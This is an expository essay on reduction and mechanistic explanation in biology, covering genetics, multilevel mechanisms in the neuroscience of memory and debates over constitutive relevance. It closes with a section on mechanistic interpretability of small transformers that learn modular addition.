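2. As a result, one amino acid differs in two of the four chains that make up hemoglobin.
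3. When the altered hemoglobin has given up its oxygen, its molecules join into long fibers.
4. The fibers make red blood cells rigid, and the cells can block narrow blood vessels.
5. In people with one normal copy, there is enough normal hemoglobin to delay the fibers, so the cells usually get through in time.

The last step explains why the disease is recessive. But Kitcher warns that the example is unusually simple, because a red blood cell is little more than a bag of hemoglobin and the explanation can ignore how the body develops. Most mutations change the timing of reactions in the embryo's cells. This may change the cells' shape, then which cells touch each other, and then which genes become active. Explaining the resulting trait requires going back and forth between molecules and cells many times.

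### How far the series goes against reduction

The order of the mechanisms helps explain why nobody derived Mendel's laws from the molecular biology of the 1960s. Replication supplies the chromosomes that later separate, but a theory of copying does not explain how they separate. Gene expression comes too late to affect which genes the offspring inherits. Classical geneticists had also explained Mendel's laws by finding something larger than the gene, the chromosome that carries it. This is the opposite of Oppenheim and Putnam's micro-reduction, which explains wholes by their parts.

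Biologists have since studied the molecules involved in meiosis too, which weakens the argument. During crossing-over, for example, the protein Spo11 helps cut both strands of the DNA, and the broken DNA then forms a cross-shaped link with the other chromosome. These steps make up crossing-over at the molecular level, rather than coming before or after it, so a reductionist could start from them.

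Kitcher replied that meiosis belongs to a general type of process, in which paired things separate and one of each pair goes to each descendant. Many different forces could separate a pair, even gravity, so a molecular account would miss what all these processes have in common. Critics respond that the molecular mechanisms of meiosis are very similar from yeast to humans. This makes Kitcher's argument much weaker when applied to genetics, though it doesn't refute his claim about all possible pair separations. Darden's series therefore describes what the two fields originally discovered better than it describes everything molecular biologists can now explain.

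The mechanisms also don't operate in as neat an order as the series shows, because cells express genes throughout life, including while they make eggs and sperm. "One after another" describes the steps in passing on a particular gene and producing a trait from it, but not the mechanisms in general.

### Three enzymes that look like one gene

In *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories*, Baetu argues that molecular details sometimes change which genes a geneticist thinks are involved, and so change the classical explanation of inheritance. Baetu calls this explanatory interference. It shouldn't happen if molecular biologists only fill gaps on either side of meiosis, since that would leave the classical explanations as they were.

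His main example is hypothetical and depends on a test that classical geneticists used to count genes. Suppose two pure-bred strains have the same recessive defect. If the mutations are in different genes, each parent can supply the working gene that the other lacks, and the offspring are normal. Geneticists then say that the mutations complement each other. If the mutations are in the same gene, the offspring have no working copy and show the defect. Morgan discovered in 1911 that the white-eye and pink-eye mutations of the fruit fly complement each other, so at least two genes must contribute to red eyes.

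Now suppose that an organism needs three enzymes, E1, E2 and E3, to process some nutrient, and that a separate gene codes for each. One working copy of each gene is enough if the other genes are intact. Two further facts mislead the breeder:

- The gene for E1 never varies in the populations that the breeder can study.
- E2 and E3 work only when joined together in a pair. Mutations in their genes fail to complement each other.

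The breeder crosses a strain that has a defective E2 gene with one that has a defective E3 gene. The offspring have the defect, so the breeder concludes that there is one gene, with a working and a broken version. A biochemist who knows about the three enzymes would expect at least three genes.

Baetu does not explain how the pairing of E2 and E3 could cause this result, but we can show one way with simple arithmetic if we assume that defective enzymes still pair, that pairing is random, and that a pair works only if both enzymes do.

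| Genes of the organism | Share of E2–E3 pairs that work |
|---|---|
| All copies normal | 1 |
| One broken copy of the E2 gene, E3 genes normal | 1/2 |
| One broken copy of each gene | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |

If the organism can manage with half of its pairs working but not with a quarter, each mutation is recessive, yet the two do not complement each other.

A careful breeder could still detect the second gene by mating the defective offspring of the cross with one another. If there is only one gene, none of them has a working copy to pass on, so practically all of the next generation is defective. If the E2 and E3 genes are on different chromosomes, on average 5 in 16 are normal, 1 with no broken copies and 4 with just one. The complementation test alone would mislead the breeder, but classical genetics has other tests, which would fail only if the two genes were so close together that crossing-over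 hardly ever separated them.

Breeding experiments could not reveal the E1 gene, because all the organisms have the same version of it. For the same reason, the gene does not affect which organisms inherit the defect. Classical geneticists did not claim to have found every gene that a trait requires. Alfred Sturtevant, who worked with Morgan, wrote that red eyes need at least five genes, although a difference in only one gene separates red eyes from white. Baetu's example therefore shows that biochemistry can reveal genes that breeding experiments miss, but it shows less clearly that the classical explanation of the inheritance pattern was wrong.

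### Mistaken genotypes in medicine

Baetu's real cases come from human genetics, where researchers cannot arrange crosses and have to work with the families they find.

Huntington's disease destroys nerve cells, and one mutated copy of a gene is enough to cause it. According to Baetu, about 5 percent of people who inherit the mutation never develop the disease, and the rest have it to varying degrees. Classical geneticists said that the mutated gene has incomplete "penetrance" and variable "expressivity", terms that describe the variation but don't explain it. Molecular biologists found that the gene contains a repeated sequence of three bases, CAG. The normal gene has fewer than 27 repeats and the mutated gene has 36 or more. The more repeats there are, the faster the nerve cells decay. The mutated gene therefore comes in a series of versions, though it had looked like a single version with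 unpredictable effects.

Researchers made this correction by changing the description of the genotype (the genes a person has), without knowing how the mutation causes the disease. This supports Baetu's claim that interference differs from gap-filling. But he goes too far in suggesting that geneticists can now do without penetrance and expressivity. They could do so only if people with the same number of repeats were all affected in the same way, and a general relation between repeats and severity does not show that they are.

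The other case concerns three connective tissue disorders that doctors have often confused. All three are dominant and have similar symptoms, so they can look like one disease caused by one gene.

| Disorder | What the mutation affects |
|---|---|
| Marfan syndrome | Fibrillin-1, a protein between cells that is thought to keep the signaling molecule TGFβ inactive |
| Loeys-Dietz syndrome | The receptors through which cells respond to TGFβ |
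| Ehlers-Danlos syndromes | The structure or production of collagen |

Baetu expects the differences to matter for treatment. A drug that blocks the TGFβ receptors might help people with Marfan syndrome but not those with the other conditions, and gene therapy for collagen could help only people with Ehlers-Danlos syndromes.

He also says that such distinctions matter for predicting how many offspring will be affected, but in most families they would not. If one parent has one mutated copy of any of these genes, each child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. The number of genes matters in rarer cases, such as when one parent has Marfan syndrome, the other has Loeys-Dietz syndrome, and a child inherits both mutations. If both mutations were in the same gene, the child would have no normal copy to pass on, and all of the child's own children would be affected. If they are in two genes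 on different chromosomes, a quarter of those children would inherit neither mutation. A genetic counselor who mistook the two diseases for one would therefore give this family the wrong odds. Explanatory interference is real, but the strongest evidence for it in this example concerns treatment rather than inheritance.

### What stays the same and what changes

Baetu doesn't conclude that Darden was wrong. He distinguishes the general schema of classical genetics, in which genes at particular places on chromosomes separate and recombine, from the explanation of a particular trait. The explanation has to say which genes are involved and where they are. There are then three ways to fill in details:

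- Biologists can open the black boxes of the general schema, as they did when they explained how DNA replicates. This is the relation that Darden describes.
- Geneticists can use breeding experiments to identify the genes behind a particular trait.
- They can use molecular biology to identify those genes instead.

Interference occurs when the last two methods give different answers, and geneticists usually accept the molecular one. They may reclassify one gene as three, or one mutation as a series, but the new genes still separate and recombine in the classical way. Baetu notes that biologists have not replaced terms such as "recombination" with molecular ones, and he sees no reason for them to do so.

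Darden's account survives the objection because none of Baetu's cases changes the order of the mechanisms or their working entities. But Baetu partly agrees with Rosenberg, whose reductionism requires only that molecular biology improve or correct other explanations. Baetu says that antireductionism is false if it means that classical explanations never need such correction. His argument does not support Nagel's reductionism, because finding the right genes for Huntington's disease is not the same as deriving the laws of inheritance from chemistry.

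The claim that "the schema stays the same" could become true by definition if every correction counts as a change of filling. Classical geneticists revised their general assumptions several times. At first they expected one gene for each trait, and later they allowed many genes to affect one trait and one gene to affect many. Darden's emphasis on working entities suggests a stricter test, by which the schema has changed if the working entities in the middle of the series are not chromosomes. By this test, the schema stays the same when one gene turns out to be three. But Kitcher mentions that particles outside the cell nucleus sometimes account for hereditary traits, and for those traits the middle of the series has to be different.

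## Memory and the brain: mechanisms at several levels

The mechanisms in Darden's account of heredity mostly run one after another, whereas those in the neuroscience of memory are nested. A rat finds its way with the help of a brain region, which depends on connections between cells, which in turn depend on molecules. The philosopher Carl Craver, who wrote *Thinking about Mechanisms* with Machamer and Darden, used this research to challenge reduction. Craver (2005) argued in *Beyond reduction* that fields integrate their research when each adds constraints to a description of one mechanism with several levels.

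### From the maze to the receptor

Removing the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, severely impairs memory in humans and other animals, as Craver (2002) describes in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting strengthening of a synapse, after which the same signal from the sending neuron produces a larger response in the receiving one. Long-term depression (LTD) is a lasting weakening of a synapse. In 1949, Donald Hebb suggested that memories might form when synapses strengthen between neurons that are active at the same time.

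A protein in the membrane of the receiving neuron, the NMDA receptor, responds to just this coincidence:

1. The sending neuron releases glutamate, which binds to the receptor and makes it expose a pore.
2. If the receiving neuron is inactive, magnesium ions block the pore.
3. If the receiving neuron is active, the magnesium leaves and calcium flows into the cell.
4. The calcium sets off a chain of reactions, which probably makes the synapse more sensitive by changing the number or behavior of another type of glutamate receptor.
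5. Over a longer time, the cell makes new proteins, which probably alter the shape of the synapse.

Craver noted in 2002 that the last two steps were speculative and that neuroscientists disagreed about how LTP works. He therefore called the whole account a mechanism sketch. The account has roughly four levels.

| Level | What happens there | How researchers study it |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | A mouse learns its way around | Mazes and other behavioral tests |
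| Hippocampus | Cells form a map of the surroundings | Recording from many cells, brain scans, removal of tissue |
| Synapse | LTP strengthens connections | Drugs, electrical stimulation and recording |
| Molecule | Receptors bind glutamate and change shape | Biochemistry and genetics |

In this section, X is at a lower level than S if and only if X is a component in the mechanism for something that S does, following the definition in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007). Being smaller than S is not enough. A virus that kills a general is much smaller than the general, but it is not at a lower level, because it is not a component of any mechanism in the general's body. Being a piece of S is not enough either. If someone diced a hippocampus into cubes, the cubes would be parts of it, but they would not be components that do anything in particular for memory.

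On Craver and Bechtel's definition, levels are local to a mechanism. Oppenheim and Putnam's six levels allowed any two things to be compared, but on this definition a synapse in a rat cannot be ranked above or below a muscle fiber in a frog, because neither belongs to a mechanism of the other. Researchers also have to discover how many levels each mechanism has.

### How fields constrain one mechanism

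A constraint here is a finding that rules out some possible mechanisms for a phenomenon. Rats remember the location of a platform from one day to the next, so the underlying change in their brains must last at least that long. The effects of removing the hippocampus narrow down where the mechanism could be. The chemistry of the NMDA receptor limits when a synapse can strengthen. None of these findings follows from the others, but a correct account of spatial memory has to agree with all of them.

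To fit LTP into such an account, researchers have to do what Craver calls looking up and looking down. Looking up means finding a mechanism in which LTP plays a part, such as the one that forms a map in the hippocampus. Looking down means explaining LTP by its own components, such as receptors and calcium. If nobody could find a mechanism that includes LTP, it would be only a curious effect that physiologists can produce in the laboratory.

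Craver's account resembles Darden and Maull's interfield theories, and part to whole is one of the relations between fields that they describe. But an interfield theory states how two fields are related, whereas Craver describes many fields revising one explanation, sometimes for decades. He also allows the result to stay patchy. According to the review of his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he compares the unity of neuroscience to a mosaic, in which theories constrain one another without a stepwise reduction to the most fundamental one.

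### Experiments that cross levels

In an interlevel experiment, researchers intervene at one level and measure the result at another. Craver distinguishes three strategies.

In an activation experiment, researchers set the whole mechanism going and watch a component. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in 1971 that certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire rapidly whenever the rat enters a particular place facing a particular way. Later researchers recorded from 70 to 150 cells at once and could work out the rat's path from the recordings. Still, the cells might not contribute to navigation if something else in the brain drives both their firing and the navigation.

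Interference experiments address this doubt by disabling a component and measuring the effect on the whole system. Morris and colleagues ran one in 1986, and Oxford University Press' *Experimental Panel 16.2* (2021) describes its design. They filled a round pool, 2.14 meters across, with water clouded by milk powder and hid a platform 10 centimeters wide just below the surface. The rats could find the platform only by learning its position relative to landmarks around the pool. Some rats received AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. It prevents LTP in the hippocampus but does not affect ordinary synaptic transmission.

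After 15 training sessions, the experimenters removed the platform and let each rat swim for 60 seconds. A rat that didn't know where the platform had been should spend about 15 seconds in each quarter of the pool. The 20 control rats spent about 35 seconds on average in the correct quarter, while the 10 rats on AP5 divided their time about equally among the four. Electrical tests confirmed that the drug had blocked LTP.

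The drugged rats could still learn to tell a stable platform from one that tipped them into the water when the two looked different and stood above the surface. This suggests that the drug had not simply made them too weak or confused to perform. The drug also left memories from before the treatment intact. According to the historical review *The 1980s*, NMDA receptors are needed to form such memories but not to store or retrieve them.

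In later work, rats that had already learned one water maze without the drug trained in a second maze on AP5. The drug almost completely blocked LTP in the hippocampus, and the rats took longer to escape during training, but they did not do significantly worse when tested without the platform. Rats with a damaged hippocampus did do worse. So the hippocampus seems to matter for this task even when its LTP does not, and AP5 may impair rats in a first maze partly because it disrupts learning how to deal with the task at all.

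Another weakness is that AP5, which Morris injected into the fluid-filled cavities of the brain, can reach receptors outside the hippocampus. In 1996 several laboratories reported results at all four levels from mice that lacked the gene for part of the NMDA receptor in only one region of the hippocampus. The synapses in that region did not show LTP under normal conditions, individual cells responded to larger and less sharply defined places, and the mice still swam around the pool at random after normal mice had learned to go straight to the platform. But deleting a gene may damage cells in other ways.

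An additive experiment strengthens a component instead. In 1999 researchers altered adult mice so that they made more of a form of the receptor typical of young mice. Their LTP came to resemble that of young animals, and they learned faster and remembered longer. Accidental damage is unlikely to explain this improvement, though it could easily explain a worse memory. Craver concludes that the three strategies are much stronger together, because each makes up for weaknesses in the others.

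### Switching a fear memory off and on

Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, used all three strategies on one set of synapses. They studied fear memory in the amygdala, a brain region essential for learned fear, rather than spatial memory in the hippocampus. If a rat hears a tone just before a mild electric shock, it comes to fear the tone. Nabavi and colleagues replaced the tone with light. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive channel into neurons that carry sound signals to the amygdala, and activated the ends of these neurons directly with light from an optical fiber. They had trained the rats to press a lever for a reward, and they measured fear by how much less the rats pressed it during the light.

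The light had no effect by itself, but rats became afraid of it if they received it together with shocks, though not if the lights and shocks came at different times. In brain slices, a standard measure of synaptic strength was 4.4 after paired training, compared with 2.1 after unpaired training and 2.4 without training. This activation experiment indicated that learning had produced LTP at these synapses.

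The experimenters then changed the synapses with light alone. They gave 900 pulses, one per second, to weaken the synapses, and five one-second bursts of 100 pulses to strengthen them. They tested the rats' fear a day after each step, except that they waited two days after training the first group.

| Group | Steps in order, with the result of each test |
|---|---|
| 12 rats | Light with shock: fear. LTD: no fear. LTP: fear. LTD: no fear. LTP: fear. |
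| 4 rats | LTD: no fear. LTP: no fear. Light with shock: fear. LTD: no fear. LTP: fear. |
| 5 rats | LTP: no fear. Light with shock: fear. LTD: no fear. LTP: fear. |

The second and third groups show that strengthening these synapses does not by itself frighten rats. LTP produced fear only in rats that had previously received the light with shocks, so it must have restored something that training had left behind. To check that the pulses changed synaptic strength as intended, Nabavi and colleagues also recorded from anesthetized rats. On average, the weakening pulses reduced the synaptic response to 82 percent of its starting value, and the strengthening pulses raised it to 118 percent.

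Repeating the light many times without a shock can also remove a learned fear, a process psychologists call extinction. LTP did not bring back a fear that the rats had lost in this way. A rat that ignores the light after extinction behaves like one that ignores it after LTD, but their brains have changed differently. Someone who studied only the lever presses could not have known this. A theory of extinction now has to allow for the difference, which is an example of a constraint passing from one level to another.

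Nabavi and colleagues concluded that LTP at these inputs may be necessary but is not sufficient for the memory. The review *Neural ensembles* goes further and calls their result the ultimate proof that synaptic plasticity causes memory. It adds that learning also changes how readily whole neurons fire. The basic finding has held up in mice. According to *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, LTD a day after training greatly reduced how often mice froze in response to a tone, for up to two weeks, and LTP restored the memory. The mice's fear of the place where they had been shocked did not change.

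### When is a part a component?

Craver turned the logic of these experiments into a criterion, which he called mutual manipulability. Suppose that S is a whole and X is something in it. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, lists what has to be true for the activity of X to be a component in the mechanism for an activity of S:

- X is a part of S.
- Some intervention that changes what X does also changes what S does.
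- Some intervention that changes what S does also changes what X does.

Synapses in the amygdala meet all three conditions. They are parts of the rat, weakening them removes the learned fear, and training the rat to be afraid strengthens them. The criterion is meant to separate a mechanism's components from parts that are merely present, but it is too permissive. A rat's heart is part of the rat, stopping it prevents all navigation, and putting the rat in a pool makes it beat faster, yet nobody thinks the heart is part of the mechanism of spatial memory. A mechanist can reply that stopping the heart affects nearly everything a rat does, whereas blocking NMDA receptors spares some kinds of learning. This reply is sensible, but it adds a requirement of specificity to the three conditions.

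Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects more generally that mechanists say a good explanation divides a system into the right parts at the right level, but don't say which parts and levels are right. Her example is a neuron divided into four chunks from one end to the other. A signal arriving at the first chunk changes its state, which changes the second, and so on until the last one releases its chemical messenger. This description is true and causal, and it shows how parts working in order produce the result, yet no neuroscientist would accept it as an explanation. Mutual manipulability does not exclude it, because interfering with any chunk can change what the neuron does, and stimulating the neuron changes what each chunk does.

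The same problem affects levels. Many mechanists say that an explanation should describe the components just below the phenomenon, but we can't know what is just below without first knowing what the components are. Saying that components are whatever competent scientists use doesn't help much, since a philosophical account of explanation was supposed to show why those choices are good.

In the memory experiments, researchers can block NMDA receptors while leaving ordinary transmission alone, and so separate two things that a neuron does. Dividing the neuron into quarters doesn't allow such selective control, because each quarter contains many kinds of receptors, channels and membrane. One could therefore prefer parts that allow selective control, but this is only part of an answer because it doesn't tell researchers when to stop dividing. Individual atoms might allow even more selective control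 if anyone could manipulate them, and most mechanists do not want to explain memory atom by atom.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that the third condition of mutual manipulability requires a logically impossible intervention. Craver had borrowed his notion of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, in which testing whether A causes B requires changing A without affecting B by any route that bypasses A. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure should not also tell the patients to relax. The third condition calls for an intervention of this kind on the whole, to see what happens to a part. But a rat's navigating consists of what its parts do, including the cells of its hippocampus, so any action that changes the navigating also changes some of the parts, and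 not by way of the whole.

Craver and Bechtel had already denied that wholes and their components affect each other causally. When someone starts to play tennis, the muscle cells begin to use more sugar. On their account, nerve signals, which are part of playing tennis, cause changes in the muscles. All the causes operate between parts, and the parts constitute the playing. This makes the objection more pressing, because Craver was using a test for causes to detect a relation he did not regard as causal.

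*Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* describes a different way to infer constitution, proposed by Baumgartner and Gebharter. Researchers try to change the whole without changing any of its parts. If they always fail, the best explanation is that the parts constitute the whole.

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), replied that the critics had conflated different questions, such as what a component is and how scientists find out. On their revised view, a component is something that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. "Top-down" and "bottom-up" experiments are then both ordinary causal tests, and the top-down kind needs no mysterious intervention on the whole. In the top-down version of the fear experiment, the researchers shine the light (the input) and observe the synapses. In the bottom-up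 version, they change the synapses and observe the lever presses (the output).

The reply has not ended the dispute. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the new account keeps the spirit of the old one while removing its confusions. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, grants that it avoids the incoherence, but argues that it does so by reducing constitution to causal mediation, which leaves nothing distinctive about the relation between levels. The charge is fair when applied to the test, since "between input and output" describes a position along a causal path rather than above or below something. A mechanist can still say that synapses are at a lower level than the rat because they are parts of it. This notion of level is weaker, but it is enough for the experiments on memory. It doesn't answer Franklin-Hall's complaint,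 though, because each quarter of her neuron also lies between input and output.

### Bickle's case for reduction

The philosopher John Bickle interprets the same kind of experiment as reduction. As Sullivan (2009) explains in *The multiplicity of experimental protocols*, Bickle holds that neuroscientists reduce a psychological process when they define it by changes in behavior, intervene on molecules, and find that the behavior changes as a result. This differs from Nagel's kind of reduction, which relies on laws and deductions.

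One of Bickle's examples concerns CREB, a protein that helps to switch on genes involved in lasting changes at synapses. Researchers put a young mouse into an adult's cage for two minutes, timed how long the adult sniffed and followed it, and repeated the test with the same young mouse 24 hours later. Adults normally investigate a mouse less the second time if they remember it. The seven normal adults did so, but the seven with much less CREB than usual investigated the young mouse as much as before, which suggests that they had not formed a lasting memory of it. Bickle holds that the molecular events, together with the neurons' circuits and their connections to the muscles, directly explain the behavior.

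In its favor, Bickle's position describes what many laboratories do and does not require laws that biology lacks. It also explains why psychology can be indispensable at the start of research without being part of the final explanation. Researchers need a behavioral test to find the right molecule, but they then explain the behavior by what the molecule does. Bickle also includes the neuronal circuits, so he does not explain memory by one protein alone.

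Even so, showing that a molecule matters is much easier than showing how it produces the behavior. A car will not start without a spark plug, but knowing this does not explain how an engine works. Mechanists want researchers to put the parts back together and show that they are enough to produce the phenomenon. In the fear experiment, LTD at one set of synapses abolished the fear, which is the sort of result Bickle calls a reduction, but LTP at the same synapses did not create fear in untrained rats. Creating the fear required something else, which an account of the synapses alone would leave out.

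### Do the laboratories study the same thing?

Sullivan objects to both Bickle and Craver. Laboratories that say they study the same kind of memory often use protocols that differ in how long an animal experiences a stimulus, how much time passes between trials, and what counts as having learned. In the CREB experiment, for example, "social recognition memory" meant that a mouse investigated a young mouse less when they met again 24 hours after a two-minute meeting. The result explains the behavior that one laboratory measured, but not necessarily what another laboratory finds with a different procedure, let alone mice's general ability to recognize each other.

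For Bickle, this means that many local results do not add up to a reduction of psychology. For Craver, it means that findings from different fields may be about different mechanisms, in which case they cannot jointly constrain one. LTP is an example, since physiologists produce it with various patterns of stimulation, and learning may not produce the same thing in an animal's brain.

The objection is weakest where researchers measure several levels in the same animals or the same strain, as the 1996 mouse studies did and Nabavi and colleagues largely did. Results can also survive a change of protocol. The later fear experiment used mice instead of rats, a real tone instead of light as the signal, and freezing instead of lever presses, and LTD still suppressed the memory. Sullivan's point is therefore best understood as a demand for such evidence before anyone combines results, not as proof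 that they cannot be combined. The water maze and fear experiments would not meet that demand as joint evidence for a single mechanism of memory, because they differ in the kind of learning, the brain region and the method.

### Unity without derivation

Other philosophers have looked for a unity of science that does not depend on deducing one theory from another. Todd Grantham argued in 2004 that fields become more unified as the connections between them grow in number or importance. These connections can be theoretical, such as knowing how the concepts of two fields relate, or practical, such as using one field's methods to generate hypotheses in another or finding ways to combine different kinds of data. His view is broader than Craver's because it counts fields as connected when they share a method, even if they share no mechanism.

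Levy (2016), in *The unity of neuroscience*, defends a "flat" view, without levels, in which neuroscience becomes unified when researchers recognize the same explanatory pattern in many places. One such pattern is a computation that divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of its neighbors. Neuroscientists have found it in several sensory systems, and one explanation covers them all, even if the cells differ and belong to unrelated mechanisms.

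A neuroscientist could accept all three views because they address different questions. Craver's account suits the link between NMDA receptors and a rat's behavior, where one thing is part of another. Levy's suits similarities between systems that are not parts of each other, which Craver's barely covers. Grantham's would count both as unity, so it is less informative about what makes a particular connection explanatory.

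### Is mechanistic explanation a kind of reduction?

Mechanists usually offer their account as an alternative to reduction, yet they explain what a whole does by what its parts do. Franklin-Hall calls this approach undoubtedly somewhat reductive. A reviewer of Craver's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sees a similar tension in it. If mechanisms explain because they are really responsible for their effects, it is hard to justify stopping at a convenient level above the one where the causes ultimately operate.

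Craver would reply that neuroscientists need to study higher levels as well as lower ones, since they cannot say what LTP is for without describing the hippocampus and the animal. But as with the sodium channel, this shows only that the higher level helps researchers find and identify components, not that the finished explanation needs premises about that level.

Whether this research counts as reduction depends on the kind of reduction meant. None of it comes close to meeting Nagel's standard. Nobody has deduced from the properties of a rat's receptors that it will spend 35 seconds in one quarter of a pool, and such a deduction would also need premises about the wiring of much of its brain. Bridge laws would be hard to find too, because "fear" meant fewer lever presses in one experiment and freezing in another, and the same lack of fear had different causes in the brain after extinction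 than after LTD.

Oppenheim and Putnam's micro-reduction is a closer match because it doesn't require such a deduction. But it could make the theory of the whole dispensable, and neuroscientists are far from being able to do without theories of learning and behavior. Mechanistic explanation is a weaker kind of reduction than either. It also explains wholes in terms of their parts, but it doesn't imply that the description of the parts will ever be complete enough to be used alone.

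## A small network that adds: deriving behavior from weights

If researchers can reduce any neural network's behavior to its weights, the easiest case should be a small network that does arithmetic, because its behavior has an exact description and it has so few possible inputs that a computer can try them all. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained such a network and worked out from its weights how it reaches its answers.

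### The network and its task

The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, and 120 − 113 = 7. Clocks work the same way with 12 in place of 113, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

The network is a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, but it has only one layer. An embedding turns each of the two numbers into a list of 128 values. A step called attention combines the two lists, and 512 artificial neurons process the result. The last weights turn the neurons' activations into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest score.

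Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got those pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. The behavioral theory is therefore simply that, given a and b, the network answers a + b modulo 113.

### The algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats addition as rotation around a circle:

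1. The embedding represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes.
2. Attention and the neurons combine these values according to two trigonometric identities:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the last weights use a third identity:
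 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results, each multiplied by a positive constant.

The score for c is thus a sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of full turns. The angle is k(a+b−c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this is a whole number only if 113 divides a+b−c. The only such c between 0 and 112 is the right answer. All five terms equal 1 for that c and are smaller for any other c.

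Take a = 100 and b = 20, with k = 14. The number 100 lies 14 × 100 = 1,400 steps around a circle of 113 steps, which is the same place as step 44. Likewise, 20 lies at step 280, or step 54. Adding the two rotations gives step 98, which is where the right answer, 7, lies (14 × 7 = 98). The table shows all five cosines and their equally weighted sum for the right answer and three wrong ones.

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
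|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 112 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

One value of k would be enough in principle. But with k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 112 would score 0.998 and the right answer 1, so a small error could reverse their order. With all five values, no wrong answer scores above 2.59.

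### Removing parts of the network

Nanda and colleagues first compared the algorithm with the network's scores and neuron activations. Five cosine terms account for 95 percent of the variation in the scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single k.

A good fit does not prove that the network relies on these patterns, so they also used ablation, which means removing or neutralizing a component to see how the output changes. This is like blocking receptors in a rat's brain, except that the researcher can remove only the intended component. They measured the effect by the network's loss, a penalty that approaches zero as the probability assigned to the right answer approaches 1. A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of about 4.73.

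| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with the simple formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten patterns and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. The improvements in the third and fourth rows are tiny in absolute terms because the loss was already close to zero, but they show that the parts of the network outside the algorithm contribute nothing useful to the answers.

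Knowing the algorithm also let researchers see that, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network gradually shifted from memorized answers to using the five frequencies. The network's answers did not show this shift, because performance on both the training pairs and the other pairs hardly changed during that period.

### Is this a derivation?

Any network that follows the algorithm exactly will provably add correctly, but the real network follows it only approximately. To deduce its behavior from its weights this way, one would also have to prove that the part of the scores the algorithm doesn't account for never raises a wrong answer's score above the right one's. Nanda and colleagues checked that part by running the network, so their evidence is experimental and not a proof.

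A simpler deduction needs no algorithm. As with the single McCulloch–Pitts neuron, one can calculate the network's answer to every possible input, here 12,769 pairs, and compare it with the correct sum. This meets Nagel's two conditions. The researchers set the bridge laws themselves when they decided which input stands for 100 and which score stands for 7.

But someone who had only this list would not know why the network adds correctly or which of its parts are unnecessary. Deducing a protein's sequence from the genetic code alone has the same limitation.

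### The same answers by a different route

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many networks to add modulo 59 and found that they do not all use the same algorithm. They call the one described above the Clock. Another, the Pizza, also places the numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies on the line halfway between their directions. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line through the center, and the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The resulting scores are

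Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the center. It is the same for every c, so it does not change which answer scores highest, but it can make its lead over the others very small. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, although their sums are 8 and 10. On a circle of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

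Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle in a Pizza network's embedding, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. The network's accuracy was 32.8 percent with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, while a Clock network with three circles still got everything right. The algorithm a network learned depended partly on its design, since stronger attention favored the Clock and wider layers favored the Pizza.

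The Clock and the Pizza do not cover every network either. Among the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 percent arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later study.

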